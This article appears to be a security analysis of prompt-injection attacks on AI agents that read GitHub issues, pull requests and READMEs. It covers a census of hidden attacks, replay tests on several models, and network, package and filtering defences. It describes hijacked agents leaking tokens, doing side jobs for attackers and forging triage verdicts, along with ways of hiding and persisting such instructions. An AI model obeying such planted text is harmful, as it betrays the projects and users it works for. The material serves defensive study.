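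SC Media reports that the vendors issued fixes and that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. That count doesn't measure successful attacks, and it excludes private repositories, where outsiders normally can't open an issue but an employee or contractor could.

### How far this is command and control

In most of these attacks, the attacker gave an order, got an answer and the attack ended, although the name Comment and Control suggests a standing channel. The table compares them with the ChatGPT demonstration and with an attack on OpenClaw described in HiddenLayer's *Exploring the security risks of AI assistants like OpenClaw*. In the OpenClaw attack, a web page got the agent to change its heartbeat file and wait for instructions from the attacker's server.

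| Attack | Orders came through GitHub | Data returned through GitHub | Instructions survived the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comment and Control | Yes | Yes | No |
| GitLost | Yes | Yes | No |
| HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw | No | No | Yes |

None of these attacks has a "yes" in all three columns. Conventional malware has combined all three, as in the Lazarus campaign of 2022. We can still only infer from separate demonstrations that an attack using an AI agent could do the same.

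Guan's attacks and GitLost lack the persistence that Brodt and colleagues require for C2 over promptware. The Codex flaw comes closer because one agent passed instructions to another through a file. However, a file in a shared workspace gives an attacker much less persistence than a line in an agent's permanent notes.

Guan's name still has some merit. Guan points out that ordinary indirect prompt injection is reactive, because the attacker has to wait for somebody to ask an agent to read the planted text. With GitHub Actions, opening an issue or posting a comment can start the agent immediately. The attacker can then read the agent's reply and post new orders in another comment based on what it revealed. That gives the attacker much of what a C2 server provides.

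As with a nightly build, the agent doesn't need to remember anything between runs. A project that runs an agent on every new issue in effect lets anyone with a GitHub account start a run at any time.

However, the attacker has less control than the operator of an ordinary C2 channel. Each order normally begins with a new post on the project's page, and a maintainer can see that post even if part of its text is hidden. The maintainer can also end the exchange by switching off the workflow, whereas somebody would have to find and remove the line in the notes of the bakery's agent.

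Switching off the workflow doesn't revoke a stolen key, so an attacker who has a working one may no longer need the agent. If the attacker has a token that can change the project's code, they could also add an instruction to the project's rules file for coding assistants. That would give the attack the persistence it lacked, although none of these demonstrations went that far.

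## How often attack text is found on GitHub

Most of the attacks described so far came from researchers, who usually tried them on repositories or agents they had set up for the purpose. These attacks show what an attacker could do to an agent, but not how often anybody tries. In a census published in November 2026, Nakibly and Babo looked for real attempts in about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, and in the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars. They found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, about one per 3.3 million items, and attacks in four READMEs.

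### From 142.7 million items to 2,281

Two-thirds of the items came from a crawl of every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which extended the census back to August 2025 and supplied the comments. The archive has large gaps. In August 2026 it held about 2 per cent as many issues as the crawl.

Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of attacks. Automatic filtering left 123 candidates, of which at least 116 were false alarms. Some were ordinary English that happened to match, and many were bug reports and tests about prompt injection.

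The researchers therefore searched for hidden text, whatever its wording. In issues, pull requests and comments, they looked only for HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that GitHub never displays. They probably missed little by doing so, because in the READMEs, where they also checked three other hiding methods, 105 of the 107 repositories with text aimed at agents used HTML comments.

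| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Collect issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Keep those with hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| First model suspects instructions to an AI agent | 34,448 |
| Second model keeps the item | 13,141 |
| Remove text copied from the project's own templates | 5,251 |
| Review every remaining item by hand | 2,281 |

The search for hidden text needed no AI. At the speed the researchers report, one laptop could search all 142.7 million items in about nine hours. The researchers then had a small, fast model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, flag anything doubtful. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reviewed each flagged item with more context, including the repository's name, which can reveal a security lab. Because the hidden text might contain prompt injections, the researchers marked it as data and instructed both models never to follow it.

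The template check removed 7,890 of the 13,141 items that the second model had kept. Many projects provide a template for new issues or pull requests, with hidden notes to whoever fills it in, and GitHub copies the whole template into each new item. If the template asks AI agents to identify themselves, the request appears in every pull request as though each contributor had hidden it there. Nakibly and Babo compared the hidden text in each item with every version of the project's templates since August 2025, and removed the items whose hidden text all came from a template.

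In the manual review, text counted as an attack if it was meant to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. Owners' tests of agents in their own repositories didn't count, nor did harmless tests that outsiders openly declared. A second reviewer labelled 243 of the items, including all 43 attacks, without seeing the first reviewer's labels. The two reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

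### The 43 attacks

Attacks made up 2 per cent of the findings.

| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A project steers its own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims an issue so that other agents leave it alone |
| Somebody steers what an AI writes | 374 | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| A project restricts or exposes agents | 345 | A form tells agents to leave the human's section alone |
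| Attack | 43 | An outsider asks a triage agent for its token |

A few of the texts in the third row are traps. One project invites automated agents to use a "special process" and put three robot emojis in the title of their pull request, so that the maintainers can tell that an agent sent it.

The most common aim of the attacks, in 19 cases, was to steal secrets available to the agent, as in Guan's demonstrations. Another 16 tried to use the agent for a side job. Eleven of those were copies of one issue, which an account posted in 11 of its own repositories on one day in June. The agent was supposed to star all the account's repositories and follow the account before fixing the bug. In another case, a coding agent built features that users of a small game requested. One user requested a new command and, in hidden text, a million points for themselves whenever anyone used it.

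The other eight attacks tried to forge an agent's verdict. One used a fake note to try to convince a triage agent that the issue had already passed review. If the agent accepted the note, it would approve the kind of text it was meant to block.

Many of the attackers chose their targets carefully. Twenty-four attacks addressed a particular agent that the targeted project ran, usually its triage agent. Nineteen were in repositories owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search company Elastic. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the project's workflow files.

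The attackers could have been criminals or researchers. A researcher hoping for a bounty would also pick a famous project and read its workflow first. Six of the attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack worked, though a thief could use them too. Nakibly and Babo counted these as attacks because the project would lose its secrets either way. The attackers mostly used established accounts. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old when the attack was posted.

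Attacks didn't become more common during the four months of the crawl. Without the eleven copied issues, the monthly counts from June to September were four, five, eight and four.

The four READMEs contained only two different attacks, each in an original repository and a renamed copy. One was an instruction for language models to buy a digital token, which the project's own lead developer had added. The other was an instruction for coding agents to run a long download and training procedure without asking the user to confirm. Nakibly and Babo also scanned 250,000 READMEs from repositories created during one week of October 2026, in case attackers preferred obscure new projects, and found no attacks.

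On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks in issues and pull requests were still online with their hidden text intact. The account behind the copied issues had removed seven of them. Only one attacked project had deleted an attack. Some other projects had closed the issue, which marks it as finished but leaves the text where an agent can read it.

Only one of the 43 had changed by November, so there is little sign that anyone was using them to keep giving agents new orders. The researchers compared only the first sixty characters of the hidden text, so they could have missed edits after that point. But their list of attack goals doesn't include getting an agent to come back for more orders, and I think the 43 were mostly or entirely one-off attacks.

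### Projects that steer their own agents

The largest category, which Nakibly and Babo hadn't expected, was hidden markers that projects used to coordinate their own agents. They found 1,519 of these in 178 projects. A marker is a short piece of text in a form that an agent, or a script working with one, is set up to recognize. Owners, members and other insiders wrote 94 per cent of the markers.

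The aidevops tools use markers to stop several agents from working on the same issue. An agent posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. If its claim came first, it starts work. In another project, a script reads a marker to decide which specialised Copilot agent gets an issue.

The practice is spreading quickly. In the crawl, the rate rose from 1.9 markers per million new items in June to 10.1 in September, and the number of projects using them rose from 11 to 69. The true total must be much higher, because almost half the markers were in comments and reviews, which the census covered only through the archive's small sample. Most of the projects are tiny, though, with a median of one star.

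These markers have an innocent purpose, but they rely on the behavior an attacker wants. The agents already return to a GitHub page, look for instructions and follow them. In the ChatGPT demonstration, Rehberger first had to get a rule into the agent's memory to produce this behavior. Here the project has written the rule itself, so an outsider only needs to post text that looks like one of the project's instructions.

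Suppose the bakery's repository is public and the baker now has two agents. The first checks each new page for the website and posts a hidden marker under those it approves. The second publishes any page with such a marker. The prankster finds a marker in the raw text of an old thread and posts a copy under a page full of ducks. If the second agent checks only the marker's wording, it will publish that page.

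The trick fails if the agent also checks who posted the marker, and GitHub supplies the author's name and relationship to the project with each comment. Nakibly and Babo didn't examine whether the projects' agents and scripts make this check, so we don't know how many could be fooled. They found 47 markers in ten projects that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check, which would be the most useful ones to forge. None of the 43 attacks copied a marker that a project really used. The fake triage notes came closest, but their format was made up.

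### Replaying the attacks

To find out whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo tested each one on five current models. Each model was set up as the kind of agent the attack targeted, such as a triage agent or a code reviewer. It received the item's title and raw text and could call tools to run a command, read a file, add a label or post a comment. The tools were dummies, so the researchers could record the calls without any of them taking effect.

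| Model | Attacks carried out | No answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 22 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, carried out eight of the attacks (19 per cent), one of them only partly. None of the eight involved the copied issue, so counting its eleven copies as one attack raises the rate to 8 in 33, or 24 per cent. Seven of the eight were aimed at triage agents. A triage agent runs on every new issue, so its owner has a good reason to choose a cheap, fast model.

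Opus gave no answer in about half the runs, which stops the attack but leaves the bug report unsorted. An outsider who only wanted to annoy a project could perhaps use such text to keep its triage agent from working.

The researchers then removed the HTML comments and ran everything again, and no model carried out an attack. This result is almost true by definition, because they used the second run as a control and counted an action as obedience only if the model took it with the hidden text present and not without it. It is still fair evidence that removing HTML comments would have stopped these attacks, all of which were in HTML comments. It is not evidence about how models respond to instructions in plain view.

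A replay can't show whether any of the 43 attacks succeeded when first posted. The projects may have used other models, and their prompts and permissions could have made the agents safer or more exposed than the researchers' imitations. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the test didn't follow any attack over several steps or weeks of check-ins.

The zero failure rates are also weak evidence because they rest on only one response to each attack. A model that obeyed attacks like these 5 per cent of the time would have about a one in nine chance of resisting all 43. A 5 per cent success rate might be enough for an attacker who can keep posting issues.

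### The base-rate problem

Suppose GitHub ran a detector over everything in the census. The detector catches every attack and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless items, which sounds excellent. It would raise about 142,700 false alarms along with the 43 real ones. The chance that any given alarm was real would be

$$\frac{43}{43 + 0.001 \times 142{,}716{,}035} \approx 0.0003,$$

or about one in 3,300. A person who needed a minute for each alarm would spend more than a year of working weeks on them. For even half the alarms to be real, the detector could make no more than one mistake in 3.3 million items.

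Among the items left after the template check, the census's second model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, and reviewers confirmed 32 of them, or 3 per cent. By then the process had wrongly labelled only about one in 145,000 of the original items as an attack, far below 0.1 per cent, but attacks are so rare that false alarms still outnumbered real attacks by about thirty to one. Of the false alarms, 101 were projects' own markers, which tend to be phrased as orders.

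The model also mislabelled 11 of the 43 confirmed attacks as attempts to steer what an AI writes, and the reviewers recognised them only because they read everything. A platform that relied on the model's attack label alone would have missed about a quarter of the known attacks and wrongly flagged 987 people as attackers.

A small project with a thousand new items a year would get only about one false alarm a year from the imaginary detector, which is easy to check. Attacks are also much more common in some repositories than average. The repository of Google's Gemini CLI received four of the 43, and the latest was number 28,901. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in one sequence, so this is at least one attack per 7,200 or so items, more than 400 times the average. Over those items, the detector would have raised about 29 false alarms and four real ones, few enough for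 a maintainer to check.

### What the census could not see

The figure of one in 3.3 million is a lower bound, because the census counted only hidden text. It would have excluded Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review, which was in the visible title of a pull request. It would also have excluded the poisoned READMEs that Kao and colleagues tested, where the instruction looked like a normal setup step. The count of four READMEs out of two million is therefore weak evidence of how common that kind of attack is.

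The census also left out private repositories, commit messages, code and the rules files that coding assistants load. Its reviewers never saw the items that the first model wrongly passed as harmless, so nobody knows how many attacks the census missed that way.

For C2, the biggest gap is that the researchers studied text and not agent behaviour, so they didn't measure whether any agent returned to a page for new instructions. If an attacker posted a harmless issue and changed it after the crawl collected it, the census would have recorded only the harmless version.

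### Evidence of use outside research

As of November 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed criminal case in which someone's AI agent repeatedly followed plain-language instructions from GitHub. The only example Brodt and colleagues list is Rehberger's ChatGPT demonstration.

Criminals have used most of the parts of this technique separately. An attack in early 2026 came close to using GitHub as a return channel. In *trivy github repository wiped by ai bot*, Robert describes a tampered-with extension for Trivy, a security scanner, that contained prompts for AI agents on the developer's own machine. One version asked the agent to write a report and upload it to a GitHub repository. The extension was available for about 34 hours. No public repository with the intended name has turned up, so there is no sign that an agent followed the prompt. Because the prompts were inside the extension,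 the attacker would have had to publish a new version to change them.

SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) reports that other attackers used a worm to target agents in June. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes evidence from Google and the security company Forcepoint that people are also planting instructions for agents in ordinary web pages.

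At least one criminal has run a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, by giving an AI instructions in plain language. According to Trend Micro, he told his own AI in Russian what he wanted, such as a list of the files on a doctor's computer, and the AI sent the commands, so he never typed them into his control server. This differs greatly from hosted instructions because the AI was working for the man who gave the orders. The same is true of Hackerbot-Claw, an AI agent that attacked projects belonging to Microsoft and others in February 2026, according to Hackread's *AI Bot Hackerbot-Claw Targets Microsoft, DataDog and CNCF GitHub Repos*.

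Ordinary malware still receives commands through GitHub. Kroll's *GARUDA C2 Malware* (2026) describes a recent example that works on Windows, macOS and Linux. Criminals can also edit GitHub pages on a scale that would suit a C2 operator. In October 2026, the group behind the FakeGit malware campaign changed almost 14,000 repositories in 34 hours, according to IT-Administrator's *Über 17.600 GitHub-Repositories verbreiten Malware*. In a sample of 441, nearly all the changes were confined to the README, where the group replaced the download link. The links were meant for people to click, but an agent following the README could have used them too.

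One likely reason criminals haven't combined these parts is that simpler attacks work. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes how somebody posted most of a batch of at least 83 hidden shell commands to 61 public repositories within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. The batch contained nearly twice as many attacks as were found against agents in the whole census. The commands targeted workflows that carelessly paste an issue's text into a command, with no AI involved, and in two cases there was evidence that they ran.

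In a much larger campaign, attackers used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts and ordinary malicious scripts. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that at least 1,835 repositories ran the attackers' code and lost credentials. Attackers who can steal credentials with ordinary scripts have little need to persuade a language model.

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence against such attacks than it would be for ordinary malware. A hijacked agent doesn't have to leave an unfamiliar program behind, and its owner might assume that the model itself caused any odd behaviour.

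## Restricting what an agent can fetch and send

An owner can make a hijacked agent less useful to an attacker by restricting what it can fetch and where it can send data, even without noticing the hijacking or recognising the planted instructions. C2 through GitHub works only if the agent can fetch the attacker's page, and theft works only if the agent can send data somewhere the attacker can read.

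Suppose the bakery's order form accepts an order for minus three croissants. A customer reports this in an issue on the website's public repository, and the baker asks the agent to fix it. The agent also has to install two libraries, one that resizes images and one that calculates the dates of public holidays. The job requires access to one repository and two packages, but most network controls would give the agent access to far more.

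### Reading and writing

A request to a website includes a method, a word that states what kind of request it is. GET asks for a page, and POST submits something, such as a comment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of its page on internet access, showed that users could limit Codex's cloud agent to GET and two related methods, HEAD and OPTIONS. Under that limit, the agent could still fetch the greeting of the day but couldn't post the bakery's flour password in a comment.

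The HTTP method only roughly indicates which way data is moving. A GET request can carry a password out in the address, for example to a server that an attacker rents on azure.com, which is on Codex's preset list. Git normally uses POST to download a repository, so blocking POST also interferes with ordinary cloning. To allow cloning but not uploading, a filter has to recognise Git's particular requests, as NVIDIA's sandbox policy does.

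Encryption hides the method as well as the path, so the proxy in the command-line version of Codex has to decrypt traffic to check it (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI MITM Hooks*). The proxy has a limited mode that permits only the three reading methods. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026), this mode turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose way of relaying traffic, because the proxy couldn't tell whether the relayed requests only read data.

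Another way to stop an agent from writing to GitHub is to withhold the credentials it would need. In September 2026, IlSoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale* described a sandbox that can keep the user's Git and GitHub credentials out of a Copilot session on the user's computer. The agent can still read public pages, but the developer has to upload its work. The protection is incomplete because an attacker could supply other credentials along with the instructions.

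ZDNet Korea's *깃허브, 반복 업무 처리하는 AI 에이전트 공개* reported in February 2026 that agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows have read-only permissions by default and write through reviewable outputs, such as pull requests and comments, which need approval to take effect. Approval can block a bad change, but it can't keep a password secret in a public pull request, because anyone can read the request before the reviewer decides. In the GitLost demonstration, the agent leaked private documents in a comment, one of the permitted outputs.

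### No network

The coarsest control is to cut the agent off from the internet. This stops both the check-ins and any direct return of data, without any need to inspect traffic. The agent still needs to reach its language model, so the block usually exempts that connection. As of June 2026, GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide* describes a setting for Agentic Workflows that disables all outside access except communication with the AI engine.

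Codex's cloud agent works offline by default once setup is over. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that the secrets a user configures for the cloud environment are available only during setup and are removed before the agent starts, so an agent that obeys a malicious bug report can't leak them.

The weak point is setup, because packages can include scripts that run during installation, when both the internet and the secrets are available. A malicious library could steal the secrets before the agent reads anything.

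npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, has since made this harder. Infosecurity Magazine reported in June 2026 that npm 12, due the following month, would no longer run install scripts automatically. Some popular packages need their scripts, so GitHub, which owns npm, lets developers approve individual ones. Approving a script reopens the gap for that package.

An offline agent can also follow instructions planted in its local copy of the repository or in an installed library. It can't fetch further instructions, but it can put stolen data or a deliberate flaw in the code it returns.

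The offline setting may not cover every tool. On a developer's own computer, Codex runs commands without network access by default but has a separate web search tool. As of June 2026, the tool normally returned results from an index that OpenAI maintains, so it would not return an attacker's edit to a page until OpenAI indexed the new version. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. In full-access mode, the tool searches live pages by default.

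The link check that OpenAI described for ChatGPT in January 2026 compares only URLs, so it wouldn't block new instructions added to a page whose URL it already accepts.

Working offline gives the developer less flexibility. If the agent finds halfway through that it needs another library, someone has to add it to the setup and start again. On a local machine, Codex can instead ask the user to approve a command that needs the network.

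### A list of domains

With a domain allowlist, the agent can install that third library itself. The list stops the agent from reading from or writing to the attacker's own server, but it applies the same rule to every page on github.com.

In Codex's local version, as of June 2026, a rule for an exact host doesn't include its subdomains, and a rule that denies an address overrides one that allows it. These rules apply only if the user turns on the network proxy. If the user turns on network access without the proxy, the agent's commands have unrestricted network access.

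GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), published on 3 April, describes settings that let an organisation turn on Copilot's firewall for all its repositories and prevent individual projects from extending the list. By default, each repository's own settings still apply.

A short list of allowed addresses causes interruptions for developers. As of August 2026, GitHub says that when Copilot's firewall blocks a request, the pull request shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. In its guide to Agentic Workflows, GitHub recommends starting with the default list, checking the log for blocked domains and adding the group of addresses each belongs to. This gets the build working quickly, but a group can include many addresses that the project doesn't need.

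GitLab, a code-hosting competitor to GitHub, warns that an agent that takes over a service on the allowlist can use that service's connections to reach other destinations. As of December 2026, GitLab's own agent sandbox always allows the customer's GitLab server. That makes sense for an agent that works on GitLab, but a planted GitLab issue would get through because its host is allowed, just as a planted issue on GitHub would.

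An allowlist also does nothing if the sandbox fails to start. By default, GitLab's agent runs without the sandbox and logs a warning if a job lacks the privileges the sandbox needs. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail instead. Copilot's sandbox for local sessions works the same way, according to IlSoftware.it, although Copilot can ask to run a command outside the sandbox unless an administrator forbids it.

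#### Firewalls for GitHub Actions

GitHub Actions has been slower to get its own filter. GitHub (2026) acknowledged on 26 March that the machines it provides for Actions jobs allowed unrestricted outbound access. It planned a firewall with rules for domains, IP addresses and request methods. The firewall would run outside each job's machine, so an attacker with full control of that machine couldn't switch it off.

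GitHub aimed to release a public preview of its firewall in six to nine months. In July 2026, it described a technical preview that logged outbound traffic but didn't block any, and it doesn't seem to have announced blocking since. Its list of planned rules doesn't mention URL paths, so the finished firewall may not be able to tell one repository from another.

Companies that need to block outbound traffic today can use an older option. Since April 2024, GitHub has let them run its machines inside their own private network on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and apply their existing outbound rules (GitHub, 2024).

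### Accounts and repositories

A filter that decrypts traffic can limit an agent to one account or one repository, because the path of a GitHub page begins with the names of its owner and repository. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* listed this kind of filtering in April 2026. However, the filter then handles all the agent's traffic unencrypted, including any passwords.

Copilot's firewall accepts paths too, but each entry only adds to what the agent can reach. To limit Copilot to the bakery's repository, the baker would also have to turn off GitHub's recommended list and add back the package registries the website needs. Even then, the firewall would allow its fixed set of GitHub hosts.

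A URL path doesn't always identify the repository. GitHub's GraphQL API receives every request at the same address, and the repository's name is in the request body. A filter that checks only paths therefore has to allow or refuse all GraphQL requests. A proxy built for GitHub can read the body and check that the repository is the one the agent is working on. It can also hold the GitHub token and add it to approved requests, so the agent never has a token to leak.

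Anthropic's proxy for Claude Code's cloud sessions applies this kind of repository rule to GitHub's API, but the agent can still get individual public files by another route. If both routes were closed, the agent couldn't read the prankster's greetings or comment on the prankster's issues. It also couldn't look up a bug report in the image library's repository, though programmers often find the explanation for a bug in somebody else's project.

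The proxy still lets through everything in the bakery's own repository, including issues that strangers post there. It can at least keep stolen data out of the replies by letting the agent read issues but not answer them. This restriction is acceptable for an agent that is fixing a bug, but a helpdesk agent has to reply to do its job.

### Approved copies and fixed versions

Repository rules don't solve the problem of libraries, because the bakery needs code written by strangers. A company can keep copies of approved packages on its own server and let the agent install only from there. The agent then doesn't need to contact GitHub or a public registry for them. But someone has to review and update the copies, and developers have to wait for new packages.

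A less laborious option is the package firewall that GitHub (2026) released as a public preview on 20 October. It sits between a machine and the package registry and checks each package against the company's policy. The policy can reject packages with known malware or vulnerabilities, reject releases whose signed evidence of origin is weaker than that of earlier releases, and set a waiting period for new releases.

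The firewall supports only npm packages and is available only to GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers. It is free during the preview, after which GitHub will charge by usage. Each machine also needs to send its requests through the firewall. If an agent can still reach the public registry directly, an attacker could plant an instruction telling it to bypass the firewall. The company should therefore leave the registry off the agent's domain allowlist.

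GitHub's database recorded more than 6,500 warnings about npm malware in the year to May 2026. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, has by default waited until a release is three days old, except for security fixes. The waiting period relies on other people finding the malware first. Cyber Security News reports that GitHub pointed to four attacks, including one on the widely used package axios, in which malicious versions were generally discovered within hours.

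The package firewall judges a release's age by the date in the package's own records, as a GitHub spokesperson explains in Help Net Security's *GitHub’s npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026). Companies can choose their own delay. A three-day wait hardly matters to a bakery when the library only resizes images. A delay wouldn't work on the greeting of the day, because the agent always receives the newest text.

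A project can stop a library from changing after review by fixing its version in the lock file, which usually also records a hash of each package's contents. The installer hashes what it downloads and refuses the package if the hash doesn't match. This stops an attacker from changing a version the bakery has already accepted, but it doesn't detect whether that version was malicious from the start.

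A commit hash does the same for code or text fetched from GitHub. GitHub admits that hashes are hard to manage at scale in Actions jobs, where a component can bring in further components that the developer never sees. In March 2026 it announced a lock file that would cover all of these components and stop a job before it started if a hash didn't match. It planned a public preview in three to six months.

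npm 12 also removes one changeable source by default. GitHub says it no longer installs dependencies straight from Git or from a web address unless the developer allows it. Both can point to something that its owner can edit, such as a branch.

Pinned versions have to be updated by hand or with a tool like Dependabot, because pinning also keeps out security fixes.

### A policy for one bug fix

The baker could combine these controls into a short policy for the croissant bug.

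1. Before the agent starts, a setup job installs the two libraries from the bakery's approved copies, in the versions the lock file records. It runs no install scripts and has no access to passwords.
2. The baker copies the customer's bug report from the GitHub page into the task. The agent can't open any issues itself.
3. The agent works on a copy of the website's code and can contact nothing except its language model.
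4. The agent can't edit the lock file.
5. The agent can't write to GitHub. It saves the fix as a file, and the baker reads the file before uploading it.

The table compares this policy with a domain allowlist that permits GitHub and the npm registry. Under the allowlist, the agent is assumed to have a token for the bakery's repository and permission to update packages.

| Attack | Domain allowlist alone | The baker's policy |
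|---|---|---|
| An issue in another repository | The agent can read it | The agent can't reach it |
| An issue in the bakery's repository | The agent can read it and reply | The agent reads it only if the baker copies it, and can't reply |
| A malicious new version of a library | The agent may install it | The setup job installs the recorded version |

An agent that can't fix the bug might search the image library's repository, where an attacker has posted an issue with what looks like a solution. The policy stops the agent from fetching that issue. If the baker finds it and pastes it in, copying from the displayed page leaves out HTML comments, which is where Nakibly and Babo found all 43 of their attacks. Any instructions in the visible text would still reach the agent.

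The policy blocks every issue in the repository except the one the baker has chosen. If the attacker is the customer who reported that bug, no network rule can help, because the agent needs the issue's text to do the job. The attacker can give the agent one order but can't send another or receive an answer. The attacker could still use that order to have the agent put a flaw in the new code, and the baker might miss it.

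Suppose the baker found the copying tedious and let the agent open the issue directly every night until the bug was gone. The attacker could then edit the issue each day and would have a C2 channel inside the one repository the agent was supposed to read.

**A changed library.** If an attacker takes over the image library and publishes a malicious version, the setup job still installs the recorded version. If the attacker tampers with the approved copy, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops. The policy doesn't catch a library that was already malicious when the bakery approved it. That library's code would run when the agent tested the website, but it would find no passwords to steal and couldn't send data out. Once the baker publishes the website, the same code may run on the web server, which has an internet connection and stores the customers' orders.

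## Restricting what an agent obeys, remembers and may do

Network rules can't keep an attacker's words out of an issue that the agent has to read. Suppose the bakery's repository now gets so many issues that the baker sets up a triage agent to read each new one and label it as a bug, a question or a misdirected cake order. The baker can't choose who writes to this agent, but can limit the effect of what they write.

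### Removing hidden text

The simplest control is a short program that runs before the model receives an issue and deletes whatever GitHub wouldn't display. It needs no AI and works the same way every time. When Nakibly and Babo removed HTML comments from the attacks in their census, none of the five models they tested carried out any of them.

Brodt and colleagues describe other ways attackers can hide text, such as using characters that a language model can interpret but many applications don't display, or making the text almost the same colour as its background. In August 2025 Rehberger showed that Jules, Google's coding agent, was vulnerable to instructions in invisible characters. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) points out that a developer could therefore assign Jules an issue that looked innocuous.

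Some projects have agents that coordinate through hidden markers, and deleting all hidden text would remove those markers too. The program could instead keep the maintainers' markers and delete everyone else's.

After this cleaning, the agent reads roughly what a person would see. Visible instructions still reach the agent, such as the one Guan put in a pull request title.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

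Developers can train a model on tasks in which a web page or file contains an instruction the user never gave, and reward it for continuing with the user's task. This training requires a large supply of attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, so that it could find and fix weaknesses before release. OpenAI said its latest models already scored too well on the usual robustness tests for those tests to reveal much.

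*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

#### What the tests found

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in the United States and Britain, studied a three-week public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 different models. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user, which is what an attacker with a standing channel would want. According to Gray Swan, the security company behind the contest, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3 per cent. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

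Those rates probably include many clumsy attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a separate Gray Swan test with "very strong" attacks, 4.7 per cent succeeded against the same model on the first attempt.

The table shows how success rates grew when attackers could try again. VentureBeat took the figures for Opus 4.6 from its system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a later comparison of several companies' models. The last three rows come from a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describe the tracker.

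| Model | Type of attack | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's "very strong" injections | 1, 10, 100 | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Injections in a constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Injections on a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1, 200 | 17.8%, 78.6% | VentureBeat |
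| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect injection benchmark | 1, 15 | 0.5%, 5.5% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same benchmark | 1, 15 | 0.2%, 2.0% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark | Same benchmark | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Injections in Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Injections in Gray Swan's tracker | Not stated | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
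| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Injections in Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For Opus 4.5, where $p$ was 0.047, the formula gives 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6 and 63 per cent, probably because attempts almost always failed in some scenarios but soon succeeded in others.

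The rate over many attempts matters more for C2. OpenClaw's heartbeat alone would give an attacker fifteen attempts in seven and a half hours.

How well a model resists attacks also depends heavily on the kind of task. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it used a graphical interface. A triage agent that only reads text is probably closer to the coding test, but a coding agent that opens pages in a browser may not be.

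OpenAI's published scores are hard to compare with these. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, the system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives a newer OpenAI robustness score from October, where higher is better. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, nearly 3 per cent succeeded.

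### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate model that sorts text or actions into categories such as safe and unsafe. It can check what the agent reads, what the agent is about to do, or both.

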